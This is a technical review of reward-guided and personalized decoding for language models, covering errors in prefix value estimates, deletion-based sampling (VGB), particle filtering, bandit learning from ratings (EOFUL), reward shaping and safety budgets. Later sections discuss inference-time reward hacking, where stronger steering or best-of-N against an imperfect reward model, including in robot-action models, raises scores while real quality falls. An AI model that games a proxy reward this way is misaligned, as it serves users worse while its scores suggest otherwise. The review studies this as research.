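A decoder uses hundreds of token scores to write one response, and every method of learning them leaves some error. To isolate the effect of that error, suppose that the system knows the reward of each complete response and has to estimate only the values of prefixes. The exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by

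W(prefix + token) = exp(V(prefix + token)/β),

which is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues express errors as ratios between the estimated and the true W. An estimate of W that is 10% too high corresponds to an error of 0.095β in the soft value. At β = 0.1, that is less than 0.01 units of reward, so strong steering needs very accurate soft values.

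### A small bias and a late score

In one of their examples, the base model chooses among the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. Exact steering would pick a and b equally often. Suppose the estimates of W are 10% too high for every prefix ending in a and correct for all others. The decoder still avoids c, but it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

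This hardly matters for one token, but over 100 tokens it makes the response made up only of a's 105 times too likely. The table shows the total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and the tilted distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses.

| Response length | W 1% too high after a | W 10% too high after a |
|---|---|---|
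| 100 tokens | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The distance grows roughly with the square root of the length until it nears its maximum of 1.

Their other example has two tokens, 0 and 1, which are equally likely under the base model. The reward is the share of ones in the response, and β is one divided by the response length, so each 1 multiplies exp(reward/β) by e. Exact steering picks 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. Suppose the estimated W for each prefix is instead the W of the prefix one token shorter. All candidates for the next position extend the same prefix, so they all get the same score and the decoder follows the base model, even though no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of 1.86.

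A trained scorer could easily be late in this way, because a word or a step in an argument is often easier to judge once it is complete.

### When errors cancel

Errors build up because the decoder normalises at every token. With estimates Ŵ, it gives a response the probability

product over tokens of base(token | prefix) × Ŵ(prefix + token) / N(prefix),

where N(prefix) is the sum of base probability × Ŵ over all candidate tokens. If N(prefix) equals Ŵ(prefix) everywhere, the estimate for each unfinished prefix appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels. Apart from a constant, only the estimate for the complete response remains. In the example with a, b and c, N is 5% higher than Ŵ after a prefix ending in b, so the errors stay in the product.

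The condition N = Ŵ is the soft Bellman equation again. Estimates that satisfy it are the exact values for some reward, though perhaps not the user's. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates does not grow with the length of the response. They suggest this explains why values read from a language model's probabilities have seemed to guide decoding better than separately trained value networks, which need not satisfy the equation.

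Log-ratios between two language models satisfy this condition if the decoder uses them at full strength with the same base model, but steering then only reproduces the other model. Methods that exaggerate the log-ratio, such as CoPe, generally no longer satisfy it, because raising every Ŵ to a power changes the two sides of the equation by different amounts.

### Letting the decoder delete tokens

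Errors also do less damage if the decoder can go back and change earlier tokens. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, studied a checker that reports only whether a prefix can still lead to an acceptable response. Like exact token scores, a checker that is always correct can reduce the work exponentially, because the decoder redraws one rejected token instead of a whole response.

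Even a perfect checker of this kind can distort the distribution. Suppose the base model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the string must contain at least one 0. Each of the seven acceptable strings should have probability 1/7. Checking token by token instead gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8 each, because the checker forces a 0 after 11. The exact rule requires the probability of success, but the checker only shows whether success is possible.

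Trained checkers make mistakes, so when using them, Botta and colleagues let the decoder erase several tokens after a rejection and replace them with the base model's most probable ones. Someone has to set how many tokens the decoder erases and how many times it may do so.

VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, derives the chance of deletion from the estimates themselves. It treats writing as a random walk between prefixes. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it makes one of these moves, with probability proportional to the weight given:

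- delete the last token, with weight Ŵ(prefix);
- add a token, with weight base(token | prefix) × Ŵ(prefix + token).

This lets the decoder use a late score to decide whether to keep a token, even though the score came too late to help choose it. In the example with zeros and ones, the total weight on adding a token is the true W of the current prefix, and the weight on deleting is the true W of the prefix without its last token. When the walk moves, it therefore deletes a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41.

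The walk also corrects the distribution. Each link between a prefix and its one-token extension has a weight, equal to the base model's probability of the extended text multiplied by that text's Ŵ. In the long run, the walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, whose weight is its base probability times exp(reward/β), so the complete responses that the walk visits follow the tilted distribution exactly, however wrong the estimates for prefixes are. Errors in those estimates only affect how long the walk takes to converge.

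Rohatgi and colleagues show that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true W, the walk needs at most on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a response of H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so it has to be rerun up to about H times, but a small change to it brings the total back to about H² steps. A 100-token response then takes on the order of 10,000 steps instead of 100, and each step scores all the candidate tokens.

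A second guarantee holds even when some estimates are far off, provided that the ratio of estimated to true W and its inverse both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the tilted distribution. It does not require the exact reward of complete responses, but it is much weaker. With H = 100 and ε = 1, it allows VGB to make a typical good response 192,000 times less likely than it should be, and 10% of the tilted distribution can be even more underweighted. The number of steps grows with H⁵. These bounds are still far better than the exponential loss that can occur without usable prefix values.

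The average must be taken over prefixes from the tilted distribution, but most training uses text from the base model. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' counterexamples, responses have 40 binary tokens, and only those that start with 20 zeros have any weight. The base model produces such an opening about once in a million responses. A value function can therefore have an average error of about one in a million on the base model's text, yet contain no information about the 20 tokens that should follow the zeros. The tilted distribution puts at least half its probability on one ending, and without the exact reward, a decoder can find that ending only by chance. A low mean squared error in the soft value is not enough either, even on text from the tilted distribution.

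### Tests of deletion

The experiments used rewards of 0 or 1, depending on whether the output met a constraint, and none involved a user's preferences. On the task with a, b and c, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small value networks on the base model's samples. VGB matched the tilted distribution more closely than ordinary token-by-token sampling did, and its advantage grew as the output length rose from five to ten tokens.

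In another constructed task, some positions are hard to evaluate, and the next token reveals whether the last choice was right. The networks learned the revealing positions long before the hard ones. In between, VGB found acceptable responses in fewer steps and less running time than ordinary sampling, which often got stuck and had to start again.

When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths more closely than ordinary sampling did, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2. The difference is about twice its standard error. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct tests. In another task, which was to write sentences without the letter "e", VGB used a simple formula in place of a trained value function and produced sentences that GPT-4o-mini judged more coherent.

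To save time, these versions of VGB stopped at the first complete response. The argument about long-run proportions doesn't apply to this shortcut, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can bias the output.

Deletion is also hard to run in parallel. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse particle filtering, which extends many prefixes side by side. At each step, the method adds a token from the base model to every prefix and gives the result the weight Ŵ(new prefix)/Ŵ(old prefix). It then copies prefixes at random in proportion to these weights, so promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear. With N prefixes, the total variation distance from the tilted distribution is at most

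H × √(C × (1 + D)/N),

where C is the largest factor by which exact steering raises any token's probability, and D measures the error in the prefix values. The running time grows only with H if all the prefixes run in parallel.

With exact values, C = 2 and 100 tokens, the bound requires two million prefixes to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The bound may be loose, but Golowich and colleagues prove that standard particle filtering needs at least about √H prefixes even when the values are exact. They remove that requirement by accepting or rejecting each new token separately. With inexact values, however, any method that chooses which prefixes to keep without using later scores needs a number of prefixes that grows nearly as fast as log H.

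Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could compute the exact values, and sampling error rose with value error as predicted. On mathematics problems, particle filtering with 32 prefixes did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But when they varied the sharpness of the value model on ten of these problems, larger value errors often went with more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, even though they also remove some right ones. Accurate sampling is therefore the wrong standard for a task that needs only one correct answer. It matters more when the user's reward is itself an estimate, because the tilted distribution limits how far the decoder can optimise that estimate.

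Whether going back helps also depends on the kind of error. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies a search for a target text, guided by estimates of the number of steps still needed. Returning to the last good prefix after a mistake can be exponentially faster than starting again. The search can remain efficient when the estimates contain independent random noise, because it can repeat an evaluation and average the results. A trained scorer usually gives the same answer every time, so repeating the evaluation wouldn't help. If an adversary chooses the errors, even a small percentage error in each estimate can make every efficient algorithm in the paper's model fail. This result does not contradict VGB's guarantee, which concerns errors in a different quantity.

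### Learning from ratings of finished responses

A new user's reward is unknown even for complete responses. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, study a system that must learn it while writing. In each round, a user sends a prompt, the system writes a response token by token without going back, and the user rates the result. (T-POP, described earlier, learns from comparisons instead of ratings.) The rating is the user's utility plus random noise, where

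utility = γ × v(base probability of the response) + (1 − γ) × θ · e(prompt, response).

Here v is a known increasing function and e is an embedding of the text, a list of d numbers. The system must learn the user's weights θ on those numbers and the constant γ, which lies between 0 and 1. It can treat v as one more feature, with weight γ, so the utility is a weighted sum. If v is the logarithm, the response with the highest utility is the most probable one under the tilted distribution with β = γ/(1 − γ). The system therefore aims for a single best response, whereas VGB samples from the distribution.

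Shin and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between the best response's utility and the expected utility of the system's response, summed over T rounds. The average loss per round stays the same if regret grows in proportion to T, but halves each time the number of rounds quadruples if regret grows in proportion to √T.

Without further assumptions, regret can provably grow in proportion to T. In the example used to prove this, responses have L binary tokens. For each prompt, one response has utility 1, another that differs only in its last token has almost as much, and everything else, including all shorter prefixes, has utility 0. The good pair changes at random from prompt to prompt, so it can't be predicted from earlier ratings. With ten tokens, the system loses at least 99.6% of the available utility.

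The user's weights are very simple in this example because only one feature matters. The difficulty is finding the response. A system could find the good pair by computing the features of all 2^L responses before writing, but the proof leaves out this method, which would be impractical for real text.

### Diminishing distance with more commons

To rule out such cases, Shin and colleagues assume that adding the same token to two prefixes of equal length never widens the gap between their utilities:

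|u(prefix 1 + token) − u(prefix 2 + token)| ≤ |u(prefix 1) − u(prefix 2)|.

This property, called "diminishing distance with more commons", supports greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest immediate utility at each step. Suppose the greedy prefix is 0.1 worse than the corresponding prefix of the best response. Adding the best response's next token to both leaves a gap of at most 0.1. The greedy decoder could have chosen that token, so its choice is at least as good, and the gap remains at most 0.1.

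The assumption is very restrictive for language. The unfinished prefixes "The mushroom is quite" and "The mushroom is not" are about equally useful, but adding "safe" to both makes one statement true and the other false, which creates an enormous gap in utility. More generally, if two prefixes of the same length have equal utility, the assumption requires them to remain equal when the same text is added to both. The utility of a prefix would have to capture everything about it that could matter later, so a user could not value an ending for how well it fits a particular opening unless the openings already differed in utility.

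Shin and colleagues also offer a weaker version, in which the gap must not widen after the same k tokens. The decoder must then compare every sequence of k tokens at each step. With 15 candidates per position and k = 3, it compares 3,375 sequences, and a reversal can still occur after the third token.

### EOFUL and its regret bound

Their algorithm, EOFUL, combines greedy decoding with an optimistic estimate of the user's weights:

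1. Fit the weights to past ratings, and form a confidence region of all the weights that remain plausible.
2. For each candidate token, compute the highest utility that any weights in the region would give to the extended prefix.
3. Add the token with the highest result, and repeat until the response ends.
4. Ask the user for a rating and update the region.

As in T-POP, optimism adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a user has rated four responses at 0.5 each, and each response had a plainness of 1 and zero for every other feature. With a penalty of 1 on squared weights, the estimated weights are 0.4 for plainness and 0 for precision. If the confidence region has width 1, the bonuses are √(1/5), or 0.45, for plainness and 1 for precision. EOFUL therefore scores a plain continuation at 0.85 and a precise one at 1, and chooses the precise one.

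With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

c × L × √(d × T × log T).

Besides diminishing distance, the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The utility is exactly linear in known features, for prefixes as well as complete responses.
- Extra end-of-response tokens leave the utility unchanged, and adding other tokens after the end lowers it.
- The uncertainty about any prefix is at most c times the uncertainty about the complete response.
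- At the first token where a response departs from the best one, the utilities of the two prefixes differ by at most ε, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The condition on uncertainty is needed because users rate only complete responses. If prefix scores depended on features that are always zero in complete responses, no number of ratings would be enough to learn them. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, the ratio c stayed below 1.25.

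The limit ε guards against a high-scoring token that leads to a poor ending. If the greedy prefix is far ahead of the best response's prefix, diminishing distance allows it to be equally far behind one token later. The limit controls this at the first token where the two responses differ. The greedy prefix could also get ahead later, and the published proof doesn't cover that case.

Together, the limit and diminishing distance make the problem almost trivial. Changing one token of the best response lowers its score by at most ε, and adding the same tokens to both versions cannot widen the gap. Applying this to each position in turn shows that every response scores within L × ε of the best one. With ε = 1/√T, even a system that writes at random has a regret of at most L × √T. This is smaller than the bound for EOFUL, so the theorem does not show that EOFUL learns anything.

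With the simulation's settings of 10,000 rounds, 30 tokens, 4,096 features and c = 1.25, EOFUL's bound is about 730,000 before its constant factor. The theory's scaling limits the loss to 2 per round, so the total can't exceed 20,000, and random writing would lose at most 3,000 under the assumptions. Shin and colleagues also treat the width of the confidence region as a constant in the last step of their proof, but their formula for the width grows with d, so their argument supports only a larger bound.

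They also consider a single prompt that recurs in every round, so they can drop the linear features. At each position, the system tries each token several times, ending the response right after it, and keeps the token with the best average rating. With 100,000 tokens and 30 positions, even trying each token once per position would take three million ratings.

### Checks on real and synthetic data

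To test for diminishing distance, Shin and colleagues took pairs of texts from datasets such as TruthfulQA and grouped their prefixes by how many final tokens they shared. They embedded each prefix by averaging a Llama model's internal states over its tokens. The average distance between embeddings tended to fall as the shared ending got longer.

This is weak support for an assumption about users, because none of the distance measures used weights fitted to anyone's ratings. One weighted all 4,096 numbers equally, and the others were general distances between embeddings. The assumption must also hold for every pair of prefixes and every token, and an average can fall even when there are many exceptions.

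Averaging can itself produce the trend. If two four-token texts each gain a token with the same internal state, the distance between their average states shrinks by 20%, whatever the token means. In a real model, the new token's state depends on the earlier text, so the shrinkage is not exactly 20%, but the method is still biased towards supporting the assumption. The embeddings of the two mushroom sentences could move closer together just as their meanings became opposite.

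The test of EOFUL used synthetic utilities and templated prompts about a software engineer's hobbies. Every weight in θ was 0.5, γ was 0.8, and the decoder chose among the 15 most probable tokens. The benchmark was greedy decoding with the true weights, which should be nearly optimal according to the theory. EOFUL's regret against this benchmark grew more slowly than the number of rounds, although learning was often slower in other runs.

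The sample responses contradict that prediction. Near the end of the run, EOFUL beat the benchmark on one prompt by 28.34 to 22.87. On another, a decoder that used the true weights with their signs reversed produced garbled characters and scored 56.36, while the benchmark wrote a sensible answer and scored −2.99. Greedy decoding therefore fell far short of the best response under the experiment's utility, so at least one of the assumptions behind its near-optimality failed. The garbled response's high score also shows that this utility had little to do with text quality.

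Token-by-token learning can also be unpleasant for the user. In the first round, EOFUL answered a question about stress after work with a string of repetitive, made-up compound words. Shin and colleagues suggest using a standard alignment method in the early rounds while EOFUL learns in the background.

A system that chooses among finished responses doesn't need any of the assumptions about prefixes. It can score complete candidates with the same kind of confidence region, and the standard theory of linear bandits then bounds its regret relative to the best candidate in each pool, provided the user's utility is linear in the features. The number of ratings needed grows with the number of features, so a user's preferences would be much easier to learn with half a dozen shared reward features than with a 4,096-number embedding.

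## Why the user's true reward may not be the best one to steer with

A system could serve a user poorly even if it knew their reward for every complete response and could sample exactly from the tilted distribution. Tilting only multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a response with low reward can remain likely if the base model gives it a high enough probability.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a political question. The base model writes a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values these at 1 and 2. At β = 1, steering with the true reward multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by 2.7. This raises its probability only to 0.23, so the user's expected utility (the average true reward) is 1.23. Steering with rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral answer's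 probability to 0.69 and expected utility to 1.69.

Steering with the exaggerated reward is better only if the KL penalty is ignored. The steered model's divergence from the base model is 1.00, compared with 0.07 under the true reward. On the usual objective, which includes this penalty, the exaggerated reward scores 0.69 and the true reward 1.16. If only utility counted, an infinite reward gap would be better still, so something else has to limit the exaggeration.

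### A game with a bounded reward

Wang and colleagues limit the reward itself. They treat steering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The leader, who supplies the reward model, has access to the user's true reward u(x, y) but may steer with any reward s(x, y) between 0 and a bound B. The follower is the language model, which samples from the distribution tilted by s. The leader chooses s to maximize the user's expected utility.

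They prove that the best choice is a threshold:

s(x, y) = B if u(x, y) > m(x), and 0 if u(x, y) < m(x).

The threshold m(x) equals the expected utility of the steered responses themselves. The reason is that a small increase in the steering reward of one response changes expected utility at the rate

(1/β) × probability of the response × (its true reward − expected utility).

For any response better than the current average, a higher steering reward helps, so the leader raises it to B. For any worse response, the leader lowers it to 0. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, which reproduces the rewards of 0 and 3.

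To find the threshold, the system samples responses from the base model and solves

sum over samples of weight × (u − m) = 0,

where the weight is exp(B/β) for samples with u of at least m, and 1 for the rest. The left side falls steadily as m rises, so a simple bisection search finds the solution. If ten samples have true rewards of 1 to 10, with B = 3 and β = 1, the threshold is 8.7 and only the top two receive the reward of 3.

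A sharp threshold proved too sensitive in practice, so the usual version is the smooth function B × σ(α(u − m)), where α sets the sharpness. For Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, the system samples ten responses to each of 10,000 training prompts, finds a threshold for each prompt, and trains the prefix scorer on the shaped rewards. Decoding then needs no more computation than before, but the scorer must generalise to prompts without a calculated threshold. For the rule of Khanov and colleagues, the system finds a new threshold at every token, weighting the ten candidates by their base probabilities. This adds only about 0.0003 seconds per token, but it still relies on prefix rewards, as that rule does.

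### What a smaller β would have done

In the political example, steering with rewards of 0 and 3 at β = 1 gives the same distribution as steering with the true rewards at β = 1/3. Exaggerating the rewards therefore has no benefit beyond what a good choice of β already gives. Wang and colleagues reply that their threshold depends on the prompt, so it effectively sets a different steering strength for each prompt.

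Even this cannot help if the aim is the most utility for a given divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) notes that tilting by the true reward gives the best possible trade-off between the two. This also holds for averages over many prompts with a single β. The threshold is best when the limit is instead a cap of exp(B/β) on how much steering can change the odds between any two responses.

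The choice of limit can matter a lot. Suppose the base model writes a poor response with probability 0.90, a good one with 0.09 and an excellent one with 0.01, and the user values them at 0, 2 and 10.

| Steering reward | β | Largest change in odds | KL divergence | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | none | 0 | 0.28 |
| Threshold, B = 3 | 1 | 20 times | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| True reward | 3.33 | 20 times | 0.32 | 1.85 |
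| True reward | 2.45 | 59 times | 1.00 | 3.73 |

With the same cap on the odds, steering with the threshold gives slightly more utility than steering with the true reward, but at three times the divergence. When the divergence is equal, the true reward gives almost twice the utility. The good and the excellent response are both above the threshold, so they get the same steering reward, which doesn't reflect how much more the user likes the excellent one. The user gets the excellent response 7% of the time with the threshold and 35% of the time with the true reward at β = 2.45.

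A threshold also magnifies errors in the estimated reward. With a sharp threshold, a tiny error that moves a response across m changes its odds by a factor of exp(B/β). The smooth version multiplies small differences near the threshold by αB/4, which is five when α = 2 and B = 10. When Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward, their results hardly changed. But unlike random noise, an error in a user weight shifts the estimated reward of every response of a certain type in the same direction.

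The version they tested also differs from the one in the theorem. For numerical stability, they capped the weight in the threshold equation at 2, which lowers the threshold for the ten samples from 8.7 to 6.4 and favours four of them instead of two. They also limited B to the range of the sampled rewards, or 1.5 times that range for Controlled Decoding. If the two political answers were the only candidates, with β = 1 and α = 2, the token-by-token version would shrink the reward gap from 1 to 0.43, and expected utility would be 1.15, lower than with the true reward.

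### Tests of shaped rewards

The experiments ran Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 test prompts from each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and harmlessness and the other made up of Reddit questions. A public reward model stood in for the user, so the tests didn't cover differences between people.

Two of the baselines come from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of reshaping rewards during training and recommends bounded ones. Minmax rescales the sampled rewards for each prompt to run from 0 to B. Meanstd subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, without setting a bound. The table shows the average reward from the same model that guided decoding.

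| Base model, prompts and decoder | No steering | Unshaped | Minmax | Meanstd | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, helpfulness, Khanov rule | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, helpfulness, Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, Reddit, Khanov rule | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, Reddit, Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
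| Llama, helpfulness, Khanov rule | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama, Reddit, Khanov rule | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

(Controlled Decoding didn't improve Llama even with the unshaped reward, so the table omits it.)

The unshaped method used its best β from a validation sweep, and the other methods used the same value, so a poorly chosen β for the baseline doesn't explain the gains. The threshold method, however, had two more settings to tune, with 15 combinations. Minmax rescales rewards linearly, which amounts to choosing a separate β for each prompt. The threshold still beat it in all six rows, so the gain must come partly from the shape of the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that under Minmax a single extreme reward squeezes the others together. A smooth threshold flattens extremes, which would be useful when an unreliable reward model scores prefixes, but this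 benefit differs from the one in the theorem.

GPT-4 rated the threshold method's responses at least as good as the unshaped method's in 66.8% of comparisons, Minmax's in 69.6% and Meanstd's in 66.7%. These rates include ties, so two equally good methods that tied a third of the time would also score 67%. The ratings also did not follow the rewards closely. For Llama on helpfulness, the rate was 59.3% against every baseline, although the baselines' average rewards ranged from 0.37 to 1.87.

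### Reward hacking limits steering strength

The argument for bounding the reward is that steering without a bound can make responses worse. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen with the unshaped Khanov rule and lowered β from 2 to 0.5, the average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this decline.

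The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. For a response of T tokens, it limits the divergence to at most T × B/β, which is 640 when T = 128, B = 10 and β = 2. It also assumes that the decoder samples tokens, whereas the tests used greedy decoding.

In the tilted distribution, as 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and estimated rewards among the responses that the system currently returns. Stronger steering therefore helps while this covariance is positive and does harm once it becomes negative. For best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this point using a calibration set with both true and estimated rewards. In a test where the two rewards disagreed only on the top 5% of responses,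 choosing a response with probability proportional to exp(reward/β), with a well-chosen β, gave a 10% higher true reward than best-of-N from about N = 50. For a new user, however, calibration would require holding back some of the few choices available for estimating the reward.

A base model that leans against the user makes the problem worse, because the system has to steer towards responses that the model rarely writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this through coverage, the average of desired probability divided by base probability over the desired responses. If the user wants a kind of response that the base model writes 1% of the time, the coverage number is 100. They prove that in some cases every method that samples and scores responses must lose at least

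¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error of the reward model).

With a mean squared error of 0.01, the loss is 0.25. As with prefix values, the error can be small on average over the base model's own text but large on the rare responses the user wants. Best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that best-of-N's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N grew. Huang and colleagues' alternative penalizes concentrating on rare responses more strongly, and its performance doesn't decline with more samples.

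Another option is to weaken the base model's lean directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the base probabilities to a power before tilting them. With the true reward at β = 1 and a power of 0.5, the neutral political answer would have probability 0.48 instead of 0.23. But a power below 1 makes all unlikely text more probable, including nonsense, so Wang et al. fit the power and the reward's weight to a small set of examples with known true rewards.

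### When the user's reward is not the only aim

A service may also need to limit harmful responses, whatever the user prefers. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, maximises the usual objective on the condition that the average safety cost, as scored by a second model, stays within a budget. The steering reward becomes

reward − λ × cost,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. To set it, LARA samples 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and weights them by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β). If the weighted average cost exceeds the budget, λ goes up, and otherwise it goes down. Average cost never rises with λ, so a binary search finds the right value. LARA repeats the search on resampled calibration data and uses a value near the top of the results as a safety margin.

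With a three-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-20, a budget of −3 required no penalty, because the average cost was already −3.50. A budget of −4 required λ = 0.61, −4.25 required 1.66, and −4.5 required 17.4. The average cost stayed within each of these budgets, but a budget of −5 was infeasible.

According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was more helpful than the safety fine-tuning method SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with reinforcement learning, gave a better trade-off than either. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. It remains unclear whether a reader would notice the difference.

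The budget applies to an average over prompts, so many harmless answers can hide a few severe failures. The theory also covers only the tilted distribution over complete responses, so λ is a heuristic in token-by-token decoding. Combining the scores doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested combined task and safety scores in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Picking one of 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, reduced hacking only modestly compared with always taking the top scorer.

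Another difficulty is that the scale of personal rewards varies between users. Suppose a response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, with λ = 0.61. If one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and no cost, their scores are 1.78 and 2, so the safer response wins. For a user with the same tastes but estimated rewards twice as large, the scores are 4.78 and 4, and the riskier response wins. A service would therefore have to put all users' rewards on a common scale or calibrate λ for each user.

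## Whether better user reward models produce better text

Tests of user reward models mostly measure how often a model predicts which of two finished responses a user chose, but users see only the text that the reward helps to produce. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) tested many of the earlier methods on both predicting choices and generating text, and found that accuracy at predicting choices was a poor guide to the quality of the text. With larger base models, a prompt containing examples from the user did better than any reward tested.

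### Three measures of success

The usual measure, reward accuracy, is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Rezk and colleagues add policy accuracy ("policy" means the system that generates the text), which applies the same test to the full score that a guided decoder uses:

sum over tokens of [log base(token | prefix) + r(prefix + token)/β].

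A comparison counts as correct if the chosen response has the higher total. The last measure compares generated text with what the user wrote, mainly by ROUGE-1, which is based on shared words. If a generated title and the user's title each have ten words and share five, ROUGE-1 is 50.

Under this formula, policy accuracy can change while the generated text stays the same, even though this metric looks closer to real decoding than reward accuracy does. Suppose the chosen response has 12 tokens and the rejected one has 10. The base model's log-probability averages −1.5 per token in both, every reward is 0 and β = 1. The totals are −18 and −15, so the score ranks the pair wrongly. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to 6 and 5, which ranks the pair correctly. The decoder would still generate the same text, because every candidate token at a position gains the same 2 points. Comparisons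 do not determine this constant, so policy accuracy partly depends on an arbitrary property of the reward model.

The comparison with the unsteered model has a related problem. Rezk and colleagues score the base model by its average log-probability per token, but their formula for guided decoding uses the total log-probability, which favours shorter responses. Guided decoding can therefore score worse than the base model even if the reward does no harm.

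### Three datasets, one with real choices

| Dataset | Training users | New users | Comparisons per new user | Reward model | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 10 | 31 | 100 | 135M | 135M to 1.7B |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 126 | 49.2 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |

Only PRISM clearly records real people's choices between responses. The users in TLDR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, probably follow an assigned rule in this study. Rezk and colleagues describe them as having binary stylistic preferences, and the best reward model predicted 87% of their choices. When Lee and colleagues tested VRF and competing methods on annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries, no method got above 64%.

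Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. For each abstract, the author's own title is the chosen response, and the title of a paper with a similar abstract is the rejected one. They first tried using titles written by a language model as the rejected responses, but simple classifiers could identify these by signs of machine writing. The titles in the final dataset are real, but no author chose between them. A reward model can also get most pairs right by checking which title fits the abstract, without any information about the author. High accuracy on Pref-LaMP is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned an author's preferences.

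The personal methods were LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL and a baseline with a separate small network for each user. For comparison, Rezk and colleagues trained GenARM and two other reward models on all users' data. Of those two, one uses the reward at the last token and the other averages a reward over all tokens. All steering used the greedy rule of Khanov and colleagues.

### Predicting choices with the decoding score

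On TLDR, the two accuracies ranked the methods quite differently.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M base | Policy accuracy, 360M base | Policy accuracy, 1.7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Separate network per user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| Pooled, last token | 73.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
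| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled, average over tokens | 38.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Base model alone | – | 62.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

PAL had the highest reward accuracy, but it didn't support guided decoding. LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy in the decoding score, and its result was the same for every base model. Its reward therefore probably outweighs the base model's log-probabilities. No other method beat the base model alone.

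Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The correlations were 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for the three base models, from smallest to largest. A correlation of 0.08 means the rankings agree on 54% of pairs, and 0.31 means they agree on about 66%.

However, only eight methods have both accuracies. Correlations between unrelated rankings of eight items have a standard deviation of 0.29 around zero, so the data can't distinguish a weak relationship from a moderate one. The averages in the table give correlations of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14, which suggests that the reported figures come from treating repeated training runs as separate data points.

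Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring formula. GenARM and the pooled model that averages over tokens differ by 15 points in reward accuracy, but their policy accuracies are almost identical for every base model. This would happen if tuning had set the weight on both rewards close to zero, leaving only the base model's total log-probability. In that case, the gap between 53% and 62% for the smallest model would come entirely from using totals instead of averages.

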